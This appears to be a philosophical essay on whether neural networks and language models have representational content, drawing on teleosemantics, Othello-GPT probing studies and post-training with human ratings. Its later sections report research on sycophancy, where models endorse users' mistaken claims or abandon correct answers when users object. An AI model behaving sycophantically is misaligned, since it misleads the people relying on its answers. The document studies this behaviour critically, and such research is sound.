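Millikan groups things that are alike because they were copied from a common source into what might be called reproduced families. Papineau's example is the copies of *Moby Dick*, which all get their words from one text. Copies of a trained classifier's file form such a family, because their weights would have been different if the original's had been. Engineers also keep and copy the file because it works. On Millikan's theory, state D in a copied dog classifier therefore has the same function as D in the original. This is a welcome result, because the chatbots people use generally run on copies of a trained file, and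 hardly any of their states would have content if copying removed it. Dretske's 1988 theory is harder to apply, because it requires the system itself to have learned, and the copy has only received the results of learning.

A random number generator could in principle produce a trained network's weights by chance. For a tiny network with 1,000 weights of 8 bits each, the probability is 1 in 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁴⁰⁸, so a whole swamp network, like Swampman, is only a thought experiment. But chance could realistically produce a small part of a network. If a unit has one weight for dogs and one for grass, each set at random to 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, then once in 121 tries, on average, the dog weight will be 1 and the grass weight 0, and the unit will respond perfectly to dogs before any training. Training would leave it unchanged, since there would be no error to correct, and a historical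 theorist would have to decide whether that counts as selection. If an engineer copied the untrained unit because it detects dogs, then under Millikan's definition, the copy would have a function that the original lacks.

Such units weaken Papineau's earlier reply because engineers can make as many of them as they like. He could answer that a single unit lacks most of the features that representational systems share.

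In distillation, engineers train a student network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. The student's outputs are copies in Millikan's sense, but its inner states may differ greatly from the teacher's, so any functions they have must come from the student's own training. If the teacher labels a fox as a dog, training rewards the student for doing the same. The student's history therefore favours the content *what the teacher labels as a dog* over *dog*. Nothing in the student's training depended on whether there was a dog in the photograph, even if the engineers chose the teacher because its outputs usually picked out dogs.

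Engineers can also merge two networks by averaging their weights, usually when both come from the same base model. Each merged weight depends on both parents, so if both inherited a state from the base model and it survives the averaging, it belongs to the same reproduced family. But merging can also produce a new state. Suppose one unit detects dogs, with a dog weight of 1 and a grass weight of 0, and another detects grass, with weights of 0 and 1. Their average has two weights of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, it responds only to a dog and grass together, which neither parent's training favoured. If the engineers try several mixtures and keep the best, that selection may give the new state a function, but a single untested merger has only the functions it inherits.

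The effect of editing a network by hand depends on what the engineer changes. If she reconnects D so that it leads to the label "cat", then on a historical theory D can still represent dogs, and the network now mislabels them. If she instead builds a new dog detector by typing in weights of 1 and 0, the detector is programmed rather than trained, so for Dretske it has no content of its own yet. For Shea, the engineer's design can give the detector a function, though its content may then derive from her purposes.

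The table extends the theories to these cases.

| Network | Millikan | Dretske (1988) | Shea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied file | same content as the original | unclear, since the copy did not learn | same content as the original |
| Match by chance | none at first | none until it learns | none until feedback stabilises its behaviour |
| Distilled | depends on the student's training | depends on the student's training | depends on the student's training |
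| Merged | inherited where the parents' states survive | unclear, since the merged network did not learn | inherited, or from choosing among mixtures |
| Edited by hand | kept in old parts; derived from the editor's purposes in new ones | kept in old parts; none yet in new ones | kept in old parts; from design in new ones |

Ahistorical theories would treat the original, the copy and the chance match alike, because all three now work the same way. It is less clear what content these theories would assign. Nanay and Piccinini define functions by the fitness or goals of organisms, and a network neither survives nor reproduces in the relevant sense. If the designers' goals replace biological ones, the content is derived. Buckner's theory fits a network better during training than afterwards, when its weights are fixed and errors no longer lead to lasting corrections.

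### The same weights with different contents

Suppose one network trains on photographs of dogs, and another on photographs of robot dogs that match the first set pixel for pixel. If both start with the same weights and take the photographs in the same order, they perform the same calculations and end with identical weights. For Millikan, state D could still be about dogs in the first network and robots in the second, if its successful use depended on dogs in the first and robots in the second. Neander's theory may give both states the same content, such as a certain doglike shape, if the two systems were selected for responding to the same visible features.

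The example works equally well with a table of numbers instead of photographs. The same figures could record loans in one office and rainfall in another, and the networks trained on them would be identical.

Inspecting the weights would not reveal the difference between a trained network and an identical one without a history. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe Lucie, whose bank rejects her mortgage application because a network called SmartCredit gave her a score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a diagram with about 150,000 connections, which doesn't help, and then turns to the training history. SmartCredit learned to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With other training data, the same program might have ended up assessing political affiliation.

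Critics object that historical theories make content unknowable in practice, but many ordinary facts also depend on history. On Papineau's account of species, an exact double of a tiger would not be a tiger if it did not descend from tigers, and a zoologist could not discover this by examining the animal. The objection is also weaker when engineers have recorded a network's training, though it still applies to someone who downloads the weights without those records.

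### Could such content explain behaviour?

A more serious objection is that historical content seems to have no effect on what a system does. If the two identical networks receive the same photograph, D occurs in both and both produce the same label. The pixels and the weights fix the output, so it makes no difference to the label whether D is about dogs or robots. Hundertmark cites several critics who conclude that historical theories make content epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effects of its own.

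A defender can reply that, as with Dretske's kitten, content explains how a state came to have its effects. In one network, D leads to the label "dog" because D used to occur when there were dogs in the photographs. In the other, D leads to that label because it used to occur when there were robots in the photographs. The weights are identical but have different explanations, just as two identical scars may come from different accidents.

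Papineau gives content another explanatory role, that of explaining when behaviour will succeed. If D means *dog*, a network that uses D to label its photographs will label them correctly when they show dogs. But he grants that an ahistorical theory can also explain success this way, and that history may add little to our understanding of how representation works today.

Richmond's two laboratories could actually exist if they studied networks. Two research groups with identical weight files would get the same results from the same experiments, even if one file came from training and the other from an extremely unlikely coincidence. Historical content therefore can't help explain why a network gave a particular output, once the weights and the input are known. It can help explain why a trained network has a state that tracks dogs, and why many separately trained networks have one, but there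 is no such explanation for the file that matched by chance.

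## Does a model trained only to predict text represent the world?

A dog classifier learns from photographs of dogs, so dogs directly caused some of its training data. A base language model has only been pre-trained, so it has learned only from text. If a state's content depends on what training selected the state for, pre-training might seem to produce states about words at best.

### The vector grounding problem

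The worry is older than language models. Classical AI programs manipulated symbols by rules that depended only on the symbols' shapes. In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how such symbols could mean anything except to the people who read them. He compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each entry leads only to other entries and never to the things the words refer to.

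Language models compute with vectors instead of symbols. Vectors are less arbitrary, since training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. But Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a vector related only to other vectors seems no more connected to the world than a word defined only by other words. Their vector grounding problem is to explain how vectors that a network manipulates solely by their numerical values could refer to things in the world, without depending on anyone's interpretation.

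In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the difficulty with a story about two castaways on neighbouring islands who exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and answers the castaways itself. Its answers may be convincing, but it has never come across a coconut, and its signal for "coconut" does not seem to be about coconuts.

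Connecting the signal to a picture of a coconut would not be enough. As Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, this only links one representation to another, and we can still ask what makes the picture about coconuts. They think two conditions, both taken from teleosemantics, would solve the problem:

1. The state stands in suitable causal or informational relations to something in the world.
2. A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

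Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models can meet the first condition because people who live in the world write the text. The model is one more link in a chain of testimony. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because other people have told us about it. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts this chain but holds that any reference at the end of it is derivative. Coelho Mollo and Millière would reply that even if the model's states depend on people to acquire content, it doesn't follow that they keep that content only as long as people interpret them.

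Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, notes a difficulty with the first condition. People often write about things that are absent, past, false or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that there is a coconut near the writer. That seems right, but text reflects general facts more clearly. People write "Paris is the capital of France" far more often than they would if Paris weren't the capital. On a weak definition of information, such as Scarantino's, a state that depends on these sentences can carry information about France. The second condition is much harder to meet, as Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves say.

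### Butlin's argument from the model's task

In 2021 Patrick Butlin argued that language models can't represent skin or rashes, because their functions are purely linguistic. On his view, the functions of a system's parts depend on the function of the whole, and a system has states that carry information about something because that information helps it perform its function. A chatbot that sorts medical patients is supposed to diagnose people, so it would probably need states that carry information about rashes. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was supposed to continue a text in a likely way. To do that, it needed to register which words were in its input, in what order, and which words tend to follow them, so it could represent the word "skin" but not skin itself.

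An obvious objection is that GPT-3 could answer many questions about the world, including 64.3 per cent of those in a trivia test for which it was given no examples. Butlin replies that true sentences are common. If GPT-3 names Richard I as the king of England before John, it may represent that John succeeded Richard, or only that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. Butlin prefers the second explanation, partly because we would expect the model to repeat common misconceptions too.

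Using the model as an encyclopedia does not make it represent the world either. Butlin thinks only the function that shaped an artefact can fix content, not a use that people find for it afterwards. This fits the etiological account of functions. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) raises a similar doubt about whether training could give a model functions directed at particular things in the world.

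Butlin is surely right that the overall task of a base model is linguistic. But it doesn't follow that each of its states has a linguistic function, because information about the world might be useful for a linguistic task. For example, a patient with a certain rash is likely to mention certain other symptoms, so a state that tracked the disease might help to predict the patient's next words. Whether pre-training produces such states depends on how models predict text.

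### Why tracking the world might help

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that tracking what a text is about is often an efficient way to predict it. Suppose a model has to predict sentences about the capitals of 200 countries, and people phrase such sentences in 50 ways. The model could memorise all 200 × 50 = 10,000 sentences, or it could store 200 capitals and 50 patterns, 250 items in total, and combine them as needed. The second method takes up much less of the network and also works for combinations missing from the training text. Training therefore pushes the model towards the second method.

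There is a formal connection between prediction and economy. An ideal code for storing text uses

−log₂ *p* bits

for a token to which the model gave probability *p*. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 takes 3. Apart from the choice of units, this is the same quantity as the loss, so reducing the loss means finding a shorter code for the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that when some structured part of the world produced the text, the shortest code will tend to follow the structure of what produced it.

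The example of the capitals also suggests a weakness in the argument. The 200 stored items might pair Poland with its capital, or they might pair the word "Poland" with the word "Warsaw". Both tables have 200 rows, so they shorten the code equally. Economy explains why a model would have one reusable table instead of 10,000 separate sentences, but it doesn't show whether the table is about cities or their names. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look for a case in which researchers have examined what a network tracks, and their main example is a board game.

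### Learning Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, one using black and the other white. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that whether a move is legal depends on the discs across the whole board, not just on the previous move. A list of moves such as "D3, C5" shows where discs were placed but not their current colours.

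Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from 20 million Othello games in which the players made random legal moves. The network had a token for each of the 60 squares where players can move. It was not given the rules or the board, and nothing in its input indicated that B4 is next to C4. Its top prediction was an illegal move 93.29 per cent of the time before training and 0.01 per cent of the time after. Memory could not explain this improvement, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers trained a new network without any of the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

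The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations. At the best layer, the probes were wrong about the contents of only 1.7 per cent of squares. Probes on an untrained network were wrong about 26 per cent of the time. Always answering "empty" would have been wrong 47 per cent of the time, so even random weights preserve some information about the board. This illustrates why the first of the two conditions is not enough, since nothing had selected the untrained network's states for anything.

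To find out whether Othello-GPT used the information, Li and colleagues altered its activations until the probe's output for a single square changed, for example from white to black. They then let the network finish its calculation. If it used these activations to work out legal moves, it should now predict the moves legal on the altered board. It nearly always did, with predictions that differed from those moves by an average of 0.12 squares, compared with 2.68 without the alteration.

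They repeated this with 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, and the average error was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The network could not have been recalling which moves usually follow such a position, because no list in its training had led to one.

The first linear probes, the simplest kind, failed to find the colours of the discs, with error rates above 20 per cent. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains that Othello-GPT encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. A direction for "mine" corresponds to black on one turn and white on the next, so a linear probe for colour is bound to perform poorly. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, report that linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" are more than 99 per cent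 accurate from the end of the fourth layer. Encoding ownership fits teleosemantics well, because the legality of a move depends on whose disc it is, not on its colour as such.

A network may carry information without using it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a single-layer network also encodes the board, but that only deeper networks use the encoding to make predictions. In the shallow network, the encoding seems to be a by-product, like a pattern inside a photograph classifier that varies with the make of camera but never affects the label.

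Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the result beyond the original network in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models of different designs on the game, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned the layout of the board and that their features were very similar.

### Hundreds of local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found that Othello-GPT works out the board from a list of moves by applying many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. A person would probably update a drawing of the board after each move, but that can take up to 60 steps, and the network has only eight layers. Under one rule, if the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the network marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is often right, but it can wrongly mark a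 disc on B4 or C4 that belongs to the player about to move. Later layers then correct the mistake.

Singh and colleagues found that short sets of if-then rules could account fairly well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. They also switched off the neurons that respond to a particular pattern of discs that makes a move legal. For squares outside the centre, this cut the move's probability to less than a hundredth of its former value in 7.7 per cent of cases when that pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.76 per cent when a different pattern did. In most cases, the network could still predict the move by some other route.

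On a theory like Millikan's, a network that relies on hundreds of rules of thumb can still represent the board. The theory looks at how later parts of the network use a state, not how neatly the earlier parts produce it. The later layers need information about whose disc is on B4 to predict legal moves, whether the earlier layers work this out by one algorithm or by many crude rules. The rule about A4 also provides an example of misrepresentation, because for a few layers a state marks a disc as the opponent's when it isn't, even though the network has received every move correctly.

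### Is there a board outside the list?

The complete list of moves, together with the rules, determines the board. If *m*₁ to *m*ₜ are the moves so far, then

board after *t* moves = *f*(*m*₁, *m*₂, …, *m*ₜ),

where *f* is the calculation that the rules prescribe. So whenever the player about to move owns the disc on B4, it is also true that the list is of a certain kind, namely the kind that leaves B4 with that player. These two candidates for the state's content can never come apart, so this is like Fodor's pond, where every fly was a black dot and every black dot was a fly.

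It is also debatable whether the 20 million games involved a world in the ordinary sense, because a program generated the lists of moves and nobody played the games. The program had to work out which moves were legal, so it presumably kept a record of the board. That record is outside the text, but it is a variable in a program rather than a physical board.

A different set of games could separate the board from the list of moves. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines a family of games, each with its own starting position and its own rules for which moves are legal and how they change the board. Two such games might allow the same opening moves but leave different discs on the board. A network given only those moves would lack the information to identify the game. If one of its states then indicated the board of the wrong game, the mistake would be about something outside the list, since the network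 would have processed the list correctly.

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that games are a special case, because a game has a fixed set of pieces and strict rules about success. They expect pre-training to produce states about the world only in limited domains, and in a later account of their argument they say they offer this part "more tentatively".

### A walk across a grid

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) uses an even simpler world, where one can calculate exactly what a network needs. A walker takes 20 random steps on a grid, moving left, right, up or down, and must finish at a fixed point. The networks receive the first few steps and predict the next one.

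Suppose that the walker is *d* squares to the right of the finish, on the same row, with *n* steps left. The chances of each step are

- left: ¼(1 + *d*/*n*)²
- right: ¼(1 − *d*/*n*)²
- up or down: ¼(1 − *d*²/*n*²) each.

When the walker is two squares away with 14 steps left, it goes left with probability 16/49, right with probability 9/49, and up or down with probability 12/49 each. The probabilities are the same when it is one square away with 7 steps left. A network could therefore predict the next step without tracking the walker's position and the time separately.

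The researchers nevertheless found position and time encoded in their transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. Attention blocks in a transformer combine information from different places in the sequence. Just after the first block, a linear probe could read off the walker's position and the time, which later layers turned into a prediction. In one version, obstacles left only up and down available at three different squares, so the next step had the same chances at each of them, but the position was still readable.

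In the same study, recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, predicted the steps just as well but did not have a separate stage for the walker's position. So whether a network has such a stage depends partly on its design, not only on what it learned to predict.

The quantities the probe recovered are also very close to the text. The main ones were the walker's horizontal and vertical positions, each divided by the number of steps so far. After the steps right, right, up and left, the horizontal figure is 1/4, which is the average horizontal displacement per step. Attention blocks take weighted averages, so a transformer probably needs very little computation to produce this figure. It describes the walker's position, but it is equally a summary of the tokens, as the Othello board is.

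### If Poland moved its capital

Unlike facts about game boards, facts about countries aren't guaranteed by any text. Williams imagines that Poland's capital officially changes from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news hardly spreads, most people go on writing that the capital is Warsaw, and nobody retrains the model. The case raises the question of whether the model makes a mistake when it completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw".

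If "Warsaw" is the wrong answer, a model that gives it has failed if its task is to name capitals, but not if its task is to predict the next token, because "Warsaw" is still the likeliest continuation. Williams thinks that the model's history determines its task, and uses Shea's idea that a successful outcome is one that helped to stabilise the behaviour in the past. A base model's behaviour stabilised because it gave high probabilities to the tokens that people had written. Pre-training doesn't test whether a likely continuation is false, so on this view "Warsaw" would still be a success.

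Suppose that, after the change, 95 of every 100 new texts have "Warsaw" and the other five have "Kraków". A model that gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.95 and "Kraków" 0.05 has an average loss of about 0.20 on these texts. A model that reverses these probabilities, in line with the facts, has an average loss of about 2.85. Training on the new texts would therefore move the second model away from the truth.

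Whether a model's output is successful is a separate question from the content of the inner states that produce it. Williams discusses an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that models sometimes get from a country to its capital by adding a vector. The vector that took one model from "Poland" to "Warsaw" also took it from "China" to "Beijing", although adding it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. This suggests that the model has something more general than a list of sentences. But the vector might represent a relation between countries and cities, or only a relation between two classes of words.

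Williams allows that a base model might represent countries' real capitals to help it predict text. For example, to continue an essay by someone with a poor grasp of geography, it might start from the true capital and then adjust its prediction towards a likely mistake. It could equally rely on word statistics alone. To tell which, experimenters would have to change the model's match with the facts and its match with the statistics separately, and see which change affected its predictions more.

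Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest another way a base model's states might come to depend on facts. A prompt can contain examples of a task, such as colour words paired with the coordinates of the colours, and a model can often continue the series without any change to its weights. Some evidence suggests that this calculation resembles a short episode of learning. But the model retains nothing when the calculation ends, so it is not obviously a process of selection. Selection at this stage might not be needed if the states have what Millikan calls derived functions, since a new activation can get its function from the weights that produce it. We would still have to ask whether the examples set a standard about colours or only about further text.

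Coelho Mollo and Millière also discuss a base model that happens to finish pre-training with exactly the same weights as a model that has learned from people's preferences as well. In their view, the base model's states have only the content that pre-training can provide.

### Are the states about word statistics?

Some philosophers conclude that the states of pre-trained models are only about language. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, says that current models have serious trouble meeting the selection condition. It argues that activation vectors and features in pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, or how often words appear together. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) similarly claims that if language models have any implicit beliefs, those beliefs are about correlations between tokens.

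Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, traces the problem to the kind of success involved. Teleosemantics became credible by explaining mental content in animals that evolved to feed and flee, and Cojocariu thinks it loses its explanatory force when success means producing adequate language.

The claim that a language model's states represent statistics may confuse what training exploited with what those states represent. Evolution exploited the statistical fact that most small dark things moving past a frog were flies, but nobody thinks the frog's state is about that statistic. It is about the thing in front of the frog, and it is right or wrong on each occasion. Similarly, a pattern in a model processing one sentence about Poland may depend on co-occurrence statistics without being about them. A sceptic would do better to say that the pattern is about this sentence and means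 something like *a word such as "Warsaw" is coming*.

Othello-GPT also poses a problem for the statistical reading. Li and colleagues changed the network's activations to fit impossible boards. No list of legal moves leads to such a board, so the training data held no statistics about what follows one. The network still predicted the right moves. A sceptic can reply that every impossible board is made up of local patterns that did occur in training, and that the network mostly works with these. This explains the result, but the patterns are arrangements of discs on squares, not facts about which moves appear together in the lists.

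Language models provide some comparable evidence. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a feature that responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in the typed face ":)", and to lines of computer code that draw eyes. A colon and the word "eye" have little in common as text, but they may share some contexts, such as talk of faces and smiles, which is presumably how the model came to connect them. Even so, the simplest description of what activates the feature mentions eyes.

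### Does a means to prediction get a function of its own?

The argument from pre-training requires a step from the claim that tracking the world helped a model predict text to the claim that some of its states have the function of tracking the world. Such steps are common in biology. Pumping blood is only a means to survival, but it is still the heart's function. A frog's state can be about flies even though selection favoured frogs for leaving descendants. So a base model's overall task of predicting text doesn't prevent its states from having functions that involve the world.

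The difficulty is that a frog depends on flies in a way that a base model doesn't depend on the capital of Poland. A fly and a pellet may send exactly the same light to the frog's eye, but only the fly feeds it. The capital affects a base model's success only through the people who write about it. Let *N* be the next token, *I* the input so far, *B* what the writer believes about the capital, and *W* which city really is the capital. If the writer is trying to state the capital, then roughly

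P(*N* | *I*, *B*, *W*) = P(*N* | *I*, *B*).

Anyone who already knew what the writer believed would predict the text no better by also learning the fact. The best thing for a model to track would therefore be what writers believe. In Williams's example, a state that meant *people think the capital is Warsaw* would be true and would explain the model's continued success better than one that meant *the capital is Warsaw*.

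The equation also helps to explain why Othello is such a favourable case. In the random games, a program chose among the legal moves, so the moves depended directly on the board and there were no mistaken beliefs about it for the network to track instead.

Training can settle whether a state tracks facts or beliefs only if the two sometimes differ. Similarly, it can settle whether a classifier's unit tracks dogs or grass only if some photographs show one without the other, such as those of dogs on sand. Writers make mistakes, tell lies and write novels, and these cases separate beliefs from facts. When the two differ, predicting the text requires tracking the belief.

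A defender can appeal to economy again. Thousands of people write about Poland, and a model would waste capacity by storing each person's belief separately. It would do better to store the capital once and note who gets it wrong, as Williams's imagined model does with its bad geographer. This is a good reason to expect one shared state instead of thousands. But the most economical thing to store is the common opinion, because it requires the fewest notes. That opinion is usually true, but after the quiet move to Kraków it would be false and still be the most economical thing to store.

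The defender has a stronger case when a fact affects a text in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about it. Suppose that harbour clerks have recorded the height of each tide for two centuries. The clerks know the heights they record, but they need not have any beliefs about the Moon's position, which still affects the next entry. A model that tracked the Moon's position might therefore predict that entry better than one that relied only on the clerks' beliefs. Weather records, laboratory measurements, the printed output of computer programs and Othello transcripts are similar.

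The theories disagree even in this case. On Shea's theory, a state in the model could represent the Moon's position, because its correlation with the Moon would help explain why the model predicts the tides correctly. Millikan's theory could give a similar answer if later layers had come to rely on that correlation. Neander's theory is stricter because it requires that responding to the nearer cause was a means of responding to the more distant one. Pre-training reverses this order, since the model, if it tracks the Moon at all, does so as a means of predicting what the clerk wrote.

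## Does later training on ratings and outcomes tie a model's states to the facts?

Pre-training doesn't reward a model for a true sentence that people rarely write, but post-training can, because it scores the model's own answers, and the people who score them usually care whether the answers are true. This is why Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument on post-training.

### How ratings change a model

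Post-training usually begins with sample answers for the model to imitate. Preference training comes next. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person chooses the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, engineers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. If *d* is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, they usually fit the scores so that

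P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ).

If raters prefer A in three out of four comparisons, *d* should be about 1.1. Once trained, the reward model can score answers in place of the raters, including ones nobody has read.

The training program then adjusts the language model's weights to make its answers score higher, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this process, in which

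new odds of A against B = old odds × *e*ᵝᵈ.

Here β is larger when the penalty is weaker. A model that was equally likely to give either answer would come to favour A by 3 to 1 if β is 1, and by 9 to 1 if β is 2. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and adjusts the weights to make the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable.

### If true answers win because they are true

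Coelho Mollo and Millière suppose that judges compare answers solely for factual accuracy, and that engineers then train the model on those comparisons with DPO. Training keeps or strengthens inner states that carry information about the facts because they help the model produce more accurate answers. On the etiological account, those states then have the function of carrying that information, even if the model isn't very accurate. When it invents something, the state responsible fails to perform its function, as a diseased heart can fail to pump blood properly. They add that helpfulness and harmlessness also depend on the world beyond language, since advice is helpful only if it works.

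Williams reaches a similar conclusion from Shea's account of success. Raters reject false or incoherent answers because of what those answers mean, so the meaning of a model's outputs helps to explain why it behaves as it does after training on ratings. On this view, such a model can have the task of giving true answers, which a base model lacks. That is a further reason to expect inner structures whose function is to match the world.

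*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* calls it odd that a procedure as marginal as post-training could determine whether a model has content, when models are impressive mainly for other reasons. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a system's impressiveness has no bearing on whether its states have content, since quite simple organisms have contentful states. Post-training might give a new function to a state that pre-training built, much as later selection gave a new function to penguins' forelimbs.

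### When the raters are wrong

In the imagined case, the judges' choices follow the truth by stipulation, but real raters choose the answer they believe is true. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs, as people express them in texts and ratings.

To take Williams's example of Poland's capital, suppose that it has moved to Kraków, but 95 of 100 raters have not heard the news and choose "Warsaw" over "Kraków". Then *d* is about 2.9. A model that starts out equally likely to give either answer ends up with a 95 per cent chance of saying "Warsaw" if β is 1, and a 99.7 per cent chance if β is 2, so stronger training makes the wrong answer more likely. If 95 of the raters had read the announcement, the model would have those same chances of saying "Kraków", even though the facts about Poland would be the same.

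Williams is right that raters select against some faults because they are faults. A rater can tell from the text alone that an answer is incoherent or irrelevant. But the rater rejects the true answer "Kraków" because she thinks it is false.

On a theory like Millikan's, what the raters believe corresponds to a frog's food. A frog that snaps at a pellet is not fed, whereas a model that gives a false answer earns the full reward if the raters believe it. This counts against a defender who might say that the raters' beliefs only link the facts to the model, as light links a fly to a frog.

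The defender can reply that different people make different mistakes. Suppose ten raters judge true-or-false questions, and each is wrong about a different tenth of them. A model that always gives the true answer matches 90 per cent of the ratings. A model that copies one rater's beliefs matches all of her ratings but 80 per cent of each other rater's, for an average of 82 per cent. A model therefore matches more of the ratings by tracking the truth than by tracking any one rater.

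However, tracking the majority's opinion works just as well in this example, because the majority is always right. The ratings therefore cannot separate truth from common opinion, just as nothing in Fodor's pond separated flies from black dots. But if all ten raters share a mistake, they will all rate the common opinion above the truth, and ratings of this kind never favour truth over common opinion.

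Raters who look things up will share fewer mistakes, but each rating still depends on what the rater believes after checking. The best defence of the claim that this training ties a model's states to the facts may be a second round of selection. A company might drop raters whose judgements turn out badly, or withdraw a model because its advice on boilers leaves people with cold houses. Selection would then work against false answers even when raters agree with them. How much this matters depends on how often someone discovers the errors.

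What counts as a good answer also depends on the company's instructions to its raters. Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that a language model, treated as a model in the scientific sense, represents a class of appropriate texts, constructed by the model's makers, rather than the world.

### Agreeable answers

Raters may also know the truth and still prefer an answer that agrees with the user. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs.

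Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken suggestion to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, and the corrections generally scored higher for the rest.

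The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made the winner more likely to be sycophantic where the reward model favoured agreement, and less likely where it favoured correction. So selection by a single reward model can favour truth on some questions and agreement on others.

Human raters' choices also vary. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examines three collections of human ratings. For each, it takes the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracts the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The differences were only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points, and were often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. For mistaken moral claims, the difference was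 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, but −2.3 in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries to study diverse values. If ratings give a model's states their functions, those functions may depend on who did the rating and what they thought they were judging.

Ratings are probably not the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. After instruction tuning, which trains a model on sample answers, the models were already at least 92 per cent as sycophantic as they were after preference training. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected.

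| Model | Base model | After sample answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |

Preference training reduced this fault in two of the models and increased it in the third. This gives the argument from post-training modest support, since ratings did more to protect correct answers than to undermine them, but the models still gave up a correct answer about half the time. Preference-trained models had also written many of the sample answers, which may have passed on the effects of earlier ratings.

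A sycophantic model may still have states about the facts. A model that abandons a correct answer must first have given it. One of its states might track the right answer while another tracks what the user would like to hear, and the second might sometimes determine the output. Sycophancy is therefore better evidence about which answers training favoured than about what the states behind those answers represent.

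### Borrowed from the raters

Cojocariu has a different objection, which would apply even if raters never made mistakes. A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, so the world that selects the frog is also the world its states are supposed to represent. With a chatbot, the rater deals with the world. She compares a piece of text with her beliefs, and the model receives only a number. The model's history of selection is therefore connected to the world through her. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly argues that language models have access to truths about the world only through the people who provide texts and ratings, and that people can easily distort those truths.

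Cojocariu illustrates the missing connection by imagining settlers who take a language model to Mars. The settlers soon use "outside" differently because there is no air there, but the model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air. The example shows that the model's states do not keep up with its surroundings, but not that they lack content. Dretske's magnetic bacteria also fail to adjust when someone brings a bar magnet near them, and that is a standard example of possible misrepresentation.

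Borrowing also seems too common to rule out content. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, and a teacher who hasn't heard about the move teaches a child the old answer, marking "Warsaw" right and "Kraków" wrong. The teacher's opinion decides which answer the child keeps. Yet the child surely ends up with a false belief about Poland, not a true belief about what the teacher thinks. If the objection to ratings implied otherwise, it would also imply that people lack many of the beliefs they seem to have about history, geography and science.

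Cojocariu can argue that testimony adds to connections a child already has from other sources. A child learns the word "hot" from burns as well as from her parents, and she has met cats before she learns what to call them. Millikan could say something similar, since on her theory a child's new concepts get their functions partly from inborn mechanisms for learning, and not only from a teacher's approval. The child can also discover errors by acting on what she was taught. If she was told that another country's parliament is in Warsaw and takes a train there to see it, she will not find it, however many people agreed with her.

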